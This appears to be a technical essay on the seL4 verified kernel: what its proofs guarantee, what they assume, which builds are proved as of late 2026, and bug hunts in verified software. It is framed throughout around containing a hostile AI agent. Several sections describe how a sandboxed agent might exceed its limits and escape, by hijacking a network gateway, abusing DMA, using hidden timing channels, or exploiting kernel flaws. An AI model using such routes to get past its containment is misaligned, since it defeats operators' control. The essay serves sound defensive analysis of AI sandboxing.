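Suppose an AI agent runs as a process on a correctly configured seL4 system. It holds two capabilities. One lets it read and write a memory buffer that contains its own code and data. The other gives it the Send right, but not Grant, on an endpoint. A gateway process receives the messages sent to that endpoint and controls the network card. A third process, the vault, holds a password and has no connection to the agent or the gateway. Each of the three processes has its own scheduling domain.

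When the agent makes a system call, it identifies a capability by number. The number selects a slot in a table that the kernel keeps in memory the agent cannot write to. Only two slots are full, so any other number produces an error. The agent cannot forge a capability because it has no way to put one in the table.

| What the agent tries | Under the theorems | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Write to the gateway's or the vault's memory | Forbidden | Integrity |
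| Obtain a capability to the network card | Forbidden | Authority confinement |
| Crash or hang the kernel with malformed calls | Forbidden | Functional correctness |
| Fill up the kernel's memory | Forbidden | New kernel objects use only free memory that the caller has a capability to, and the agent has none |
| Work out the vault's password from anything it can read | Forbidden | Confidentiality |
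| Write and run any program inside its buffer | Permitted | The buffer is its own |
| Send the gateway any message at all | Permitted | Send right |
| Dislodge threads waiting at the endpoint | Permitted | Any endpoint capability can sometimes reset the endpoint |
| Learn when the gateway is ready to receive | Permitted | A send completes only when the receiver is ready |

The forbidden rows hold for any code the agent runs, including code it writes after studying seL4's source. The most important permitted row is the one about messages. If the gateway's code has a buffer overflow, the agent may be able to take over the gateway with a carefully built message and so control the network card. Or the agent may ask the gateway to upload a file, and the gateway may do it. In both cases, the kernel would have behaved exactly as proved. The vault would still be safe, because the gateway has no access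 to it either. But if a developer later let the gateway read the password, the policy would permit a flow from the vault to the gateway and on to the agent, and only the gateway's code could prevent it.

### What proof can and cannot show

In 2009 Klein and colleagues accepted the objection that a specification can be wrong, but pointed out that seL4's is a third the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, and that it uses simpler concepts. The security theorems leave even less to check. In the two-capability example, a person has to read a policy with a handful of arrows and decide whether they are the right ones. That decision can't be proved correct because, as Klein and colleagues put it in 2014, the idea of "the right system" is not a formal one.

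*N* in the inevitable-bug argument is zero for the code and properties that the theorems cover. Failure to find a proof does not establish that a bug exists. The 18 unmatched functions at optimization level 2 may all be correct, and an unverified kernel may be secure without anyone knowing it.

A proof also guarantees nothing when one of its assumptions is false, even if the assumption is nearly true. If a hardware fault changes one bit in a page table, the integrity theorem no longer applies and can't be used to estimate the damage, which could range from none to write access to the whole kernel.

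## What the seL4 proofs assume

The theorems apply to a real machine only if it meets certain conditions. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven, concerning assembly code, boot code, hardware, the management of caches and address translation, the kernel's own use of memory, DMA devices, and hidden information channels. Trusting the proofs also requires assuming that the logic is consistent and that the prover checked them correctly. The security theorems further require the system to start with the right distribution of capabilities.

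Several of these assumptions involve the translation lookaside buffer (TLB) or the IOMMU. The TLB is a small store of recent address translations, which saves the processor from consulting the page tables every time. The IOMMU, which Arm calls a System MMU, translates and checks the addresses that devices use, much as page tables do for programs.

| Assumption | If it were false | Could code in a sandbox affect it? | Work to remove it |
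|---|---|---|---|
| About 340 lines of Arm assembly are correct | One program could read or damage another's register contents | Yes, since every system call runs some of this code | Other groups have verified similar code |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code are correct | The kernel could start in a state that breaks its invariants | No, but it could exploit the bad state afterwards | Proof of an earlier version's design |
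| The hardware behaves as the model predicts | Any guarantee could fail | Sometimes, by running computations that disturb the hardware | Verifiers can add known faults to the model |
| The kernel manages caches and the TLB correctly | A program could keep access to memory it had lost, or the kernel could crash | Yes, if it has capabilities for managing memory | A formal model of the TLB, in progress |
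| The kernel's own reads and writes go where the model puts them | The kernel could overwrite the wrong data | Only through a condition that the verifiers overlooked | A model from first principles, separate from the main proof |
| DMA devices are absent or behave well | A device could overwrite the kernel | Yes, if it gains control of a driver | IOMMUs and verified drivers |
| The model includes every channel for information (confidentiality only) | Secrets could leak | Yes, and this assumption is known to be false | Proofs about processor state; research on timing |
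| The system starts with the right capabilities | A program would have rights that nobody meant to give it | No, but it could use the extra rights | A verified design for the program that sets up the system |
| The logic is consistent and the prover is sound | A defect could survive in "proved" code | No | A small trusted core and a separate proof checker |

### Assembly and boot code

The assembly code mostly handles kernel entry and exit, saving a program's registers when the kernel takes over and restoring them afterwards. The proof assumes that each assembly function works correctly and does not modify the C program's memory.

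In July 2026 the developers disclosed that this assumption had been false for some verified configurations. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reports that the kernel had failed to switch one register properly between guest operating systems on Arm machines in hypervisor mode. With the right timing, one guest's kernel could overwrite the value another was about to read. Ordinary applications could not do this, and the developers rated the severity as medium.

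Boot code is a different case because it runs before any sandbox exists. The main proof shows that each kernel call preserves the invariants, but it assumes that boot code has established them. The team once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct at the level of its executable design, and in 2014 Klein and colleagues reported progress on bringing boot code back into the verification. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* still lists kernel startup among the features that no verified configuration covers, and the Foundation's *Development Roadmap*, which extends to 2028, includes no project to verify it.

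### Hardware and memory

The proofs assume, as every programmer does, that the hardware works, but it can have faults. Klein and colleagues remark that errata, the manufacturer's lists of known faults, are often the longer sections of processor manuals. One of their development boards kept delivering interrupts that the kernel had switched off. The formal model rules this out, so code to handle such interrupts would count as dead code that should be removed. Verifiers can change the model to allow the fault and then prove that the kernel raises an alarm. They can do this only for faults they know about, and a hostile program can provoke some chip faults.

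The proof assumes that the kernel manages the cache and TLB correctly, which includes clearing old entries whenever it needs to. This is easier to get wrong than it may seem. Suppose the kernel takes a block of memory from one program and gives it to another. It deletes the first program's page table entry, but the TLB may still hold the old translation, and the first program can keep using the block until the kernel clears that translation.

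The July 2026 release also fixed a crash in this area. On 32-bit Arm machines without hypervisor mode, a program could request cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. The kernel did not check for this, and the resulting fault crashed the whole system. The flaw was present in every earlier version, including verified configurations, and the seL4 Foundation rated it critical. To trigger it, a thread needed the right to rearrange its own memory mappings. The agent in the two-capability example had no such right, and the two standard frameworks for building seL4 systems do not give it to components. But a component with a capability to unallocated memory could create threads that had this right, so functional correctness did not in practice rule out such a component crashing the kernel.

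The seL4 proof fully covers the page tables that protect programs from one another. Its virtual memory assumption concerns the kernel's own memory. The model treats that memory as one flat, consistent space, although the kernel's reads and writes also go through address translation. The kernel has the same fixed mapping of physical memory in every program's address space, which justifies this simplification. The verifiers stated the conditions under which the model is accurate and proved that the kernel meets them.

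Nothing forces the verifiers to list every condition that the kernel's use of virtual memory must meet, and the seL4 Foundation says "you have to trust us" on this point. In other parts of the proof, Isabelle would reject an argument that left out a case. Researchers at Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, have modelled the kernel's use of virtual memory from first principles, so the gap isn't inherent in the method. The group still describes a full treatment of the TLB as an unsolved problem.

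### Devices that bypass the processor

Direct memory access (DMA) bypasses the page tables that confine programs. To receive data, a network driver gives the card a physical address, and the card writes there directly. If the driver supplies the address of the kernel's own data, the card overwrites that data.

Gerwin Klein wrote on the seL4 mailing list in December 2015 that the proof has to assume the absence of DMA, because seL4 does not enforce it and in general no kernel can. Whoever builds a system must check the assumption for that system.

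In the two-capability example, an agent that took over the gateway gained control of the network card, but the vault stayed safe because the gateway had no access to the vault's memory. With an ordinary network card and unrestricted DMA, the gateway does have access, because it can direct the card to overwrite the vault or the kernel, or to read the password and send it out. The vault is then safe only if something confines the card, or if the gateway's code is good enough that the agent can't take it over. Without an IOMMU, the driver is therefore part of the trusted computing base of the entire machine.

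With an IOMMU, the kernel decides which memory each device can reach, so a hostile driver can't direct its device elsewhere. Klein wrote that in this case "seL4 is in control and you're fine". However, the proofs don't cover the kernel code that manages IOMMUs. The seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the configurations that support them, on both Arm and x86, as unverified, and the roadmap has no project to verify them. A builder who needs DMA must therefore choose between a proved kernel that relies on trusted drivers and an unproved configuration that doesn't. The unproved configuration is probably safer when the driver is large and complicated, because the IOMMU code is much smaller than the driver.

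The other remedy is to verify the drivers. In *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake*, Zhao, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) report the first verification of a fast driver for a realistic device, a common 1-gigabit Ethernet card. Pancake is a small programming language they designed for writing drivers that can be verified. It has no undefined behaviour, and programs cannot allocate memory while running, so its complete formal definition takes only a few hundred lines.

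The programmer annotates the driver with preconditions, loop invariants and the results each function must guarantee. A tool translates the annotated code for automatic solvers, which do most of the proving. Pancake's compiler has its own correctness proof, so properties of the source code should carry over to the machine code. The work took one team member with no previous verification experience about three person-months. The verified driver runs nearly as fast as the C version.

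The compiler's main theorem does not yet cover the calls that the operating system makes to a driver after startup, which is when the driver does most of its work. Verifying a driver also does not verify the card. Verification is easier because seL4 drivers can be very small. Trustworthy Systems' *Research on Device Drivers* gives the example of an Ethernet driver with under 600 lines, where the Linux driver for the same device has close to 5,000. Graphics processors, on which much AI work depends, have far larger drivers, so the three months for an Ethernet card is a poor guide to how much work verifying one of those would take.

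The developers have eliminated one assumption about devices. Device registers appear to a driver as memory addresses but do not behave like memory, and the proof used to assume that nobody would confuse the two. A trusted setup program could make that mistake and crash the kernel. CSIRO's *Introducing Device Untyped Memory in seL4* (2016) describes how the developers added a separate type of capability for device memory, included it in the model, and proved that the kernel never accesses device memory as ordinary memory, whatever the setup program does.

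### Information the model leaves out

The confidentiality theorem covers what a program can learn from its registers and from the memory it can read. It assumes that there are no other sources of information, but the seL4 Foundation says, "We know this not to be the case." Timing is the best-known of these other sources.

When the confidentiality proof was new, the seL4 team warned that it could miss a register that the kernel never reads. If the kernel also failed to clear that register when switching programs, one program could leave a message there for another, and the proof would still succeed. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) recounts that within a month Anna Lyons found such a channel on the processor for which the team had verified seL4. The kernel was not clearing a small piece of state that the processor uses to coordinate access to shared memory. Two programs that were supposed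 to be isolated could conceivably have used it to signal to each other.

The team then used a detailed model of the Arm instruction set to look for other state of this kind, and proved integrity and confidentiality properties of the instructions. These proofs cover any state in the model, but not undocumented features of a particular chip.

### The first capabilities

After booting, the kernel gives the first program, called the root task, full rights to all remaining memory and devices. The root task creates the other programs and distributes capabilities to them. If it gives a sandbox one capability too many, the integrity theorem applies only to a looser policy that includes the extra capability, not to the intended policy.

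When a system is specified in capDL, a program called the root task builds it from its description. Klein and colleagues proved that this program either halts the machine or leaves it with exactly the objects and capabilities in the description, apart from differences in physical addresses. In 2014 the proof covered the program's design but not its C code. Another theorem shows that a capDL description can be translated into a security policy without losing any relevant rights, so a person can check a policy with a few arrows instead of thousands of capabilities. Only one verified configuration, for a 32-bit Arm board, includes a proof of system initialisation.

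All of this concerns startup. A company that runs AI agents would probably create and destroy sandboxes all day, and the program managing them would still be distributing capabilities long after the verified initialiser had finished. June Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that building on a verified seL4 configuration does not make a system verified. Users also have to design the system well, initialise it correctly and verify its trusted components.

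### The logic and the prover

The seL4 proofs assume that the axioms of higher-order logic don't contradict each other. If they did, anyone could prove anything, including that a faulty kernel was correct, and much of mathematics would also be in doubt. A bug in the prover is more plausible, but Isabelle's trusted core is small, and a separate program can recheck its proofs. Z3 and SONOLAR, the solvers that check the machine code, offer less assurance.

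An agent in a sandbox can't influence a proof checked before the agent started. A flaw in the prover would help the agent only if it had hidden a real defect in the kernel, and the agent would still need to find that defect. The seL4 Foundation advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the other assumptions first. The record so far supports this advice, since the 2026 flaws and Lyons's channel all came from those assumptions.

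### The fine print

Toby Murray, first author of the confidentiality proof, and Paul van Oorschot argue that such proofs have side effects on the system. Verifiers change the code to complete the proof, and they restrict how people may deploy the system. Some of these changes stop real attacks, others serve only the proof, and a few may introduce weaknesses that the proof cannot detect. Nobody has a good way to measure how many fall into each group.

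Their main example is interrupts, the signals devices send to the processor when an event needs handling. seL4 does not isolate one program's interrupts from another's, so the confidentiality theorem requires all interrupts except the timer's to be off. Drivers must instead check their devices repeatedly. No version of the theorem existed for systems that need only to keep memory separate and could tolerate a leak through interrupts. The scheduler that the team added for the confidentiality proof may also create timing channels.

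Some changes, however, were clearly worth making. Verifying seL4's fast path for short messages exposed a few defects in unusual cases. The extra checks increased the time per message from 224 processor cycles to 259, and later optimization reduced it to 227. The interrupt restriction is also easier to justify for an AI sandbox than for a system whose components all come from trusted authors, because a hostile agent might use any channel it found.

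Critics also complain that proofs are brittle. A one-line change to the code can invalidate a large amount of reasoning, and when one assumption fails, it is hard to tell how much of the guarantee still holds. Most people never read the assumptions. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free". Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main theorem well enough to teach it.

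The seL4 Foundation replies that assumptions "are not limitations or problems". An explicit list of them lets someone deciding whether to trust a kernel examine a few small, specific pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. Klein made the same point in 2009, writing that the proof takes "7,500 lines of C code out of the equation" and that an attacker would have to look at the assumptions.

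The reply is correct as a comparison with ordinary kernels. The unproved assembly and boot code come to about 1,540 lines, roughly a sixth of the kernel. Users of an unverified kernel must make nearly all the same assumptions about hardware and devices, and must also trust the rest of the code. But a short list of assumptions can still take a lot of work to justify. Without an IOMMU, the one-line assumption that DMA devices behave correctly covers the hardware and driver of every such device.

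The 2026 flaws give some support to each side. They were where Klein had said to look, but the cache flaw had been in every earlier version, even though the Foundation says people had thoroughly reviewed that part of the kernel by hand. A short list helps only if somebody keeps checking it, and Murray and van Oorschot complained that few people outside certification laboratories had any incentive to do so. This has started to change. The developers concentrated on validating assumptions in the July release, and for the next one they audited code in verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. They thank Anthropic in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* for reporting a number of the issues. Attackers can read the same list, and 1,540 lines is very little for an AI model to search.

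Murray and van Oorschot asked whether a proof loses all its value when a single assumption fails, and they expected that it would not. The structure of the seL4 proofs supports that expectation. A hidden channel undermines confidentiality but not integrity, because the integrity theorem does not assume that such channels are absent. Even when a failed assumption does affect integrity, the defects that the proof exposed in the C code are still fixed, and an attacker still has fewer bugs to find. But the proof no longer guarantees security against attackers of unlimited skill, because nobody can say that *N* is zero, though it may be very small.

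## Which seL4 configurations are proved

Only particular builds of seL4 are verified. The kernel's source code contains alternatives for different processors and optional features, and a developer chooses among them when compiling it. The proof applies to the C code that remains after those choices. According to the seL4 Foundation, the whole proof fails unless every function that the kernel can reach in that code has either a proof or an explicit assumption. Turning on a feature adds code that may have no proof.

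One build option can make a large difference to what is proved. Of two 32-bit Arm boards, the seL4 Foundation lists every kind of proof, down to the machine code, for the Sabre Lite, but only functional correctness for the i.MX8MM, whose build supports floating-point arithmetic.

Most configuration changes break the proofs, but developers can safely change a few settings, such as the number of scheduling domains. The seL4 Foundation's *Known caveats in the seL4 API and implementation* recommends editing the configuration and rerunning the proofs.

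The choice of board matters less than it used to. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025), Gerwin Klein reports that the share of supported Arm platforms with a verified seL4 rose from 13% to 90% in a year. The Foundation now offers verification support for all of them.

### Coverage in late 2026

The table shows the status of the proofs at the end of October 2026. AArch64 is the 64-bit Arm architecture, and x64 is the 64-bit architecture of Intel and AMD processors.

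| | 32-bit Arm | AArch64 | 64-bit RISC-V | x64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes | No |
| Binary correctness (C to machine code) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hypervisor mode | Functional correctness only | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality | No | No |
| IOMMU support | No | No | No | No |
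| Mixed-criticality (MCS) configuration | Design only, not C code | In progress | Functional correctness, since June 2026 | No |
| Multicore with one shared kernel | No | No | No | No |
| Static multikernel | No | In progress | No | No |

Proofs in different rows do not combine. The MCS build for RISC-V has a functional correctness proof, but the RISC-V integrity proof covers only the default build. The x64 proof leaves out the fast path for short messages, and as of May the RISC-V fast path had not yet been proved.

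The seL4 Foundation's list of configurations omits binary correctness for RISC-V, but Trustworthy Systems counts it as done. The Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describe work to extend the binary tools, which so far handle only 32-bit Arm and RISC-V.

x64 has the largest verified kernel, at 16,000 lines against about 10,000 for RISC-V, and the fewest theorems. Its C code matches its specification, but nobody has proved that this specification keeps programs apart. Earlier proof work on seL4 did find access control violations in a specification. Much of the specification is common to all four architectures, so a similar hole on x64 would most likely be in the parts that deal with x64 hardware.

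### What changed in 2026

Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, announced the confidentiality proof for AArch64 on 21 August. It followed the proofs of functional correctness in 2024 and integrity in 2025. At the end of October, it was the most recent completed proof in the seL4 Foundation's news.

The AArch64 build always runs in hypervisor mode, which made the security proofs harder. In the seL4 Foundation's summit abstracts, Ryan Barry of Proofcraft explains that the proofs had to cover two new kinds of object, virtual processors and floating-point state. The kernel loads the contents of both into physical registers, and the data may remain there after the kernel switches to another program. The register leak that the developers fixed in July involved this sort of state, but the faulty code was outside the proof and was assumed to be correct. AArch64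 is now the only architecture on which the integrity and confidentiality theorems cover seL4 as a hypervisor. This is useful for AI agents because their tools mostly expect Linux, which would need to run in a virtual machine.

The MCS configuration controls processor time the way capabilities control memory. Heiser gives the example of a machine with a critical control loop that runs every 100 milliseconds and needs 20 milliseconds each time. If the loop has the highest priority, the network driver may have to wait 20 milliseconds and may lose packets. If the driver has the highest priority, a faulty or hostile driver can keep the loop from running at all. Under MCS, the driver can interrupt the loop but may use only, say, 2 microseconds in every 10. A company could limit an agent's share of a processor in the same way.

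Proofcraft completed the functional correctness proof for MCS on RISC-V in June 2026 and is now porting it to AArch64. According to the seL4 Foundation, several of the defects fixed in version 16.0.0 were found during these proofs. Security proofs for MCS do not exist yet, and the Foundation will make MCS the default only when they do.

### Schedules that can change

The confidentiality theorem depends on a fixed schedule of domains. Until 2026, developers wrote this schedule in a C file and compiled it into the kernel. *Runtime Domain Schedules* (Klein, Kolanski and Zupancic, 2025) called that arrangement a stop-gap. Each new schedule required compiling a new kernel, so nobody could distribute a verified kernel in binary form and let customers set their own schedules.

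Version 15.0.0 replaced the compiled schedule with a table that programs can fill in while the system runs, as the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* (2026) records. Each entry in the table is a pair (domain, duration), and the pair (0, 0) marks the end of a schedule. A table might begin:

(1, 500), (2, 500), (0, 0), (1, 5), (2, 5), (0, 0)

The kernel keeps a starting position in the schedule. If it is 0, domains 1 and 2 alternate in long turns, which suits virtual machines that are still booting. A program can change it to 3 to make them alternate in short turns and respond faster. The switch takes effect at once, so the kernel never follows a half-written schedule.

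Only a program that holds a domain capability can do any of this. The existing confidentiality proof assumes that no such program remains once the system is set up. A static system can meet this condition by filling in the table at startup and then deleting the capability. A company that adds and removes agents all day would probably have to keep the capability, and would then have to argue separately that the program holding it reveals nothing through its choice of schedule.

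Fixed turns also waste processor time. If 50 agents share a core and each has its own domain, each gets 2% of the core's time, even when the other 49 are idle.

### Why more than one core is hard

The project calls seL4 the world's most highly assured operating system kernel. *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Lewis, 2024) adds the footnote "only when running on a single core" to that slogan.

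The refinement proof treats each kernel call as one uninterrupted step. This is reasonable on a single core, because no other program can run until the call ends. With two cores, a second call can change the kernel's data while the first is still running.

Before reusing a block of memory, seL4 checks that the block's capability has no children. If a kernel did this without locking, a call on another core could create a child just after the check, and the kernel would then reuse memory to which a program still had a capability. This error occurs only when the two calls overlap, because each is correct by itself.

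The number of combinations grows very quickly. Two calls of *m* and *n* steps can interleave in

(*m* + *n*)! / (*m*! × *n*!)

different orders. For two calls of 10 steps each, that makes 184,756, and for two calls of 20 steps, about 138 billion. Real kernel calls are often much longer.

A method called rely-guarantee lets a proof cover all the orders without going through them one by one. The verifier states what other cores may change while a piece of code runs (the rely) and what that code may change (the guarantee). Every fact used in the proof must remain true after any change the rely permits. Lewis points out that such methods work for small, self-contained algorithms, whereas seL4 has more than 500 closely connected functions and over a million lines of existing proof. His team has built a prototype framework meant to reuse as much of that proof as possible. In the existing proofs,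 a function takes a state and gives a set of possible results and final states. In the new framework, it also gives a trace of the changes made along the way, including those made by other cores.

seL4's ordinary multicore version avoids most interleavings with a single lock, so that only one core at a time can work on the kernel's shared data. But the verifiers would still have to prove that the lock works and that the code outside it is safe. Version 16.0.0 fixed a defect of this kind on x86. If one core stalled another just as a thread there was entering the lock, the kernel could corrupt its record of where that thread should resume.

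Applications on other cores also keep running while one core is in the kernel. Suppose the length `n` in the earlier copying example were in memory that the application could write to. The application could pass the check with `n` at 64 and then, from another core, raise `n` before the loop finished. The verifiers must therefore prove that the kernel never relies on data that a program can change while the kernel is using it.

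### One kernel per core

The static multikernel approach runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core, and each copy has its own part of memory. Let *a* be a step of the first kernel and *b* a step of the second. If neither step touches anything that the other reads or writes, their order makes no difference:

*a*(*b*(*s*)) = *b*(*a*(*s*))

All 184,756 possible orderings of the steps in the two 10-step calls then end in the same state, and the verifier can reason about each kernel alone, largely with the existing proofs. Programs on different cores communicate through interrupts between cores and through shared memory, which the kernels allocate but never access.

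The equation depends on the kernels staying separate, which the verifiers still have to prove. By 2024, Lewis's team had verified the one addition to the kernel's interface, the interrupts between cores, as sequential code. The remaining stages are to prove the separation of resources, allow for several kernels at different places in memory, and finally prove functional correctness with full concurrency. Lewis prefers this route because assurance grows at each stage, whereas a proof of the shared kernel would give none until finished. The seL4 Foundation's roadmap schedules completion for the third quarter of 2028.

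The multikernel may also be faster. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney reports in the seL4 Foundation's summit abstracts that the single lock can add around 50% overhead to critical operations, while separate kernels keep the low overhead of a single-core system. However, the multikernel is less flexible. McLeod (2022), in *Multiprocessing on seL4 with verified kernels*, notes that programs have to organize communication between cores themselves, which the shared kernel would do for them. The division of memory is also fixed when the machine starts. If the boot software gave two kernels overlapping memory, the argument for both would no longer hold.

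### A server for AI agents

Suppose a company wants to run AI agents on a 64-core x64 server, each in its own Linux virtual machine, with fast network cards that use DMA. The verified x64 build of seL4 has a proof that its C code is functionally correct, but no proof of integrity, confidentiality or binary correctness. It also uses only one core, cannot host virtual machines and has no IOMMU support.

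The company needs all three of those features, and turning on any one of them produces an unverified build, so none of the seL4 theorems would hold for the kernel on this server. The kernel would still be small and share much of its code with verified builds. It should therefore have far fewer bugs than Linux, but that is no reason to set *N* to zero.

Some of the features are also incomplete. As of August 2025, the seL4 Foundation had tested Intel's IOMMU with only two chipsets, and seL4 could not yet control the interrupts that devices send through it. A company therefore could not securely give an untrusted virtual machine direct access to a device. The multicore kernel does not support the domain scheduler, which is the mechanism behind the confidentiality theorem.

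Recent releases show that the missing proofs matter. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a null pointer error, of a type that functional correctness rules out, that let programs crash multicore Arm builds in hypervisor mode. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed a crash that had been present since version 4 in x86 builds that use VT-x, Intel's hardware support for virtual machines.

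Version 16.0.0 then fixed a kernel escape that the seL4 Foundation rated critical. The flaw had existed since version 13 in x64 builds that host 64-bit guests. It let a malicious guest run its own code with full kernel privilege if it had help from its virtual machine monitor, an ordinary program that manages the guest. Heiser had written in March 2026 that a monitor cannot break isolation and so is not part of the trusted computing base, but this was untrue for these builds. An agent would have had to take over both its own Linux kernel and the monitor to exploit the flaw in seL4, the last barrier.

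An Arm server would be a better choice. The AArch64 proofs already cover virtual machines, and the seL4 Foundation says that developers can set up a static multikernel without changing the kernel. Each core would then run code very close to the proved version. The company would still have to trust the compiler, the division of memory and the IOMMU code. It would also need new startup software, because seL4 builds for Arm fix the memory layout at compile time, but Arm servers report theirs only at boot.

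## Bugs found in verified software

If a proof is correct and its assumptions hold, the verified program has no bugs of the kind the proof rules out. Since 2011, several groups have tested that prediction by searching verified programs for bugs, using random inputs, close reading and, most recently, AI agents. Most of the programs were not kernels, but their proofs support the same kind of claim as seL4's.

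### Random tests of a compiler and a compression library

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing on 11 C compilers, including CompCert, the verified compiler that the seL4 team once tried. The researchers used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs, each of which ends by printing a checksum of its variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran every version and compared the checksums. If one version's checksum differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it had a bug. This works only if a program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined.

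"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. Every compiler tested, including the verified compiler CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Six CompCert bugs produced wrong code, all in unverified parts of the front end, which reads the C source. In one of them, CompCert treated a signed comparison with −1 as unsigned. Two more bugs occurred because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected the bad instructions.

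In every other compiler tested, Csmith also found bugs in the middle stages, which optimize the program. It found none in CompCert's middle stages, which are verified, in six years of processor time. Its success on the other compilers makes weak tests an unlikely explanation. The result is little evidence about features that Csmith never generated, such as floating-point arithmetic, recursion and function pointers. CompCert's main developer responded to the bug reports by extending the proof to some of the front-end code where the bugs had been.

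*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar hunt in April 2026, in which an AI agent looked for bugs in lean-zip. Ten AI agents had written this version of the zlib compression library and verified it in Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. The tester first removed the theorems and documentation, because the attacking agent might have given up if it knew the code was verified. The agent, a version of Claude, ran 16 fuzzers, which feed a program altered inputs and check for crashes. They ran the code 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours. The agent also wrote 48 test files modelled on known flaws in the original zlib.

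A search for flaws in lean-zip found no memory errors in its own code, but it found two bugs. The module that reads archive files did not check the size stated in a file, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had written a specification for that module. The other bug was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. When a program requested an extremely large buffer, the runtime's size calculation wrapped round to a small number, and it allocated far too little memory. Every version of Lean up to then had this flaw, and every proof about a Lean program had rested on the assumption that the runtime was correct.

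If the 105 million clean runs had used independent random inputs, the fraction *p* of all inputs that trigger a memory error would probably be under 3 in 100 million. This is because the chance of seeing no errors in *n* runs would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. But an attacker can choose inputs deliberately to trigger a rare bug. If a bug appeared for only one value of a 64-bit number, 105 million random tests would have about one chance in 170 billion of hitting it. Fuzzers do better than random testing because they keep inputs that reach new code, but they still can't show that no bug remains.

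### The code next to the proof

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified research prototypes IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers, which follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent. Such protocols are hard to implement. The researchers read the code and specifications, duplicated and dropped network packets, made disk operations fail, and checked whether bugs in one system also occurred in the others.

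"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the thin unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim worked correctly only if a single read from the network always returned a complete request. It also erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps could lose data. Another flaw let a client hide extra commands inside an ordinary request. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components, and the study found no bugs in its shim.

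One of the 11 bugs involved code generated from a verified program. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that built a list of the missing entries ran out of stack memory and crashed. The proof did not cover how much memory the function would need.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues reviewed a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in real use and counted 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. They warned against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that a fair test would give another technique the same resources and see which produced more reliable software. Neither Fonseca's study nor the other bug hunts ran such a test. The objection matters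 a great deal when deciding how to spend a budget, but less for a sandbox that has to withstand a very strong attacker, where even one remaining bug may be too many.

### Specifications that a wrong program satisfies

A specification gap is a difference between what was proved and what people needed to be true. One of lean-zip's main theorems, slightly simplified, is that for any data *d* smaller than a gigabyte:

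decompress(compress(*d*)) = *d*

lean-zip's round-trip theorem states that decompressing the output of `compress` returns the original input. This would also be true if both functions returned their input unchanged, but that program would compress nothing and couldn't open compressed files from anyone else. lean-zip does compress files, and it has other proofs about the compression format, but the round-trip theorem alone doesn't rule out such a program. The theorem also covers only files that `compress` produced, and an attacker would supply some other file.

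IronFleet's specification did not require servers to recognize duplicate requests, although its code did recognize them. Clients resend a request when they get no answer, so a server that misses the duplicate may credit a £10 deposit twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled duplicate detection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. They also combined the specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single operation could change the counter to any value.

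IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this, and that their definition of correctness did not include handling each request exactly once. They added a comment to the code saying so. Still, a user who assumed it did would have relied on a guarantee that did not exist, and the researchers had not noticed at first that it was missing.

Deliberately breaking a program is a useful way to look for gaps in its specification. If the proof still succeeds after somebody removes a safety check, the specification never required that check. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of code and reruns the verifier. For three functions in IronFleet, the tool needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to rediscover a known gap. The same method could be applied to a kernel, though rerunning a large proof thousands of times would be slow.

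AI is making proofs easier to produce, and *Pre-QED* (2026) argues that the main difficulty is now deciding what to prove. It discusses an AI pipeline that produced machine-checked proofs for 239 entry points in 123 software libraries and found hundreds of bugs on the way. The pipeline's specifications were fuzz harnesses, short programs that pass inputs from a fuzzer to a library. Developers had written them for testing, not to state everything the library should do. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a similar experience with using AI agents to verify the small xv6 kernel. Several times, the team discarded days of an agent's work and started again with a more precise goal.

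### A hypervisor with a specification but no full proof

pKVM is a hypervisor that Google developed to protect Android's kernel and virtual machines from each other. Researchers have specified it in detail and tested it against the specification, but they have not fully proved it correct. Bugs in pKVM are therefore not failures of a proof. They show what a good specification can uncover in ordinary code.

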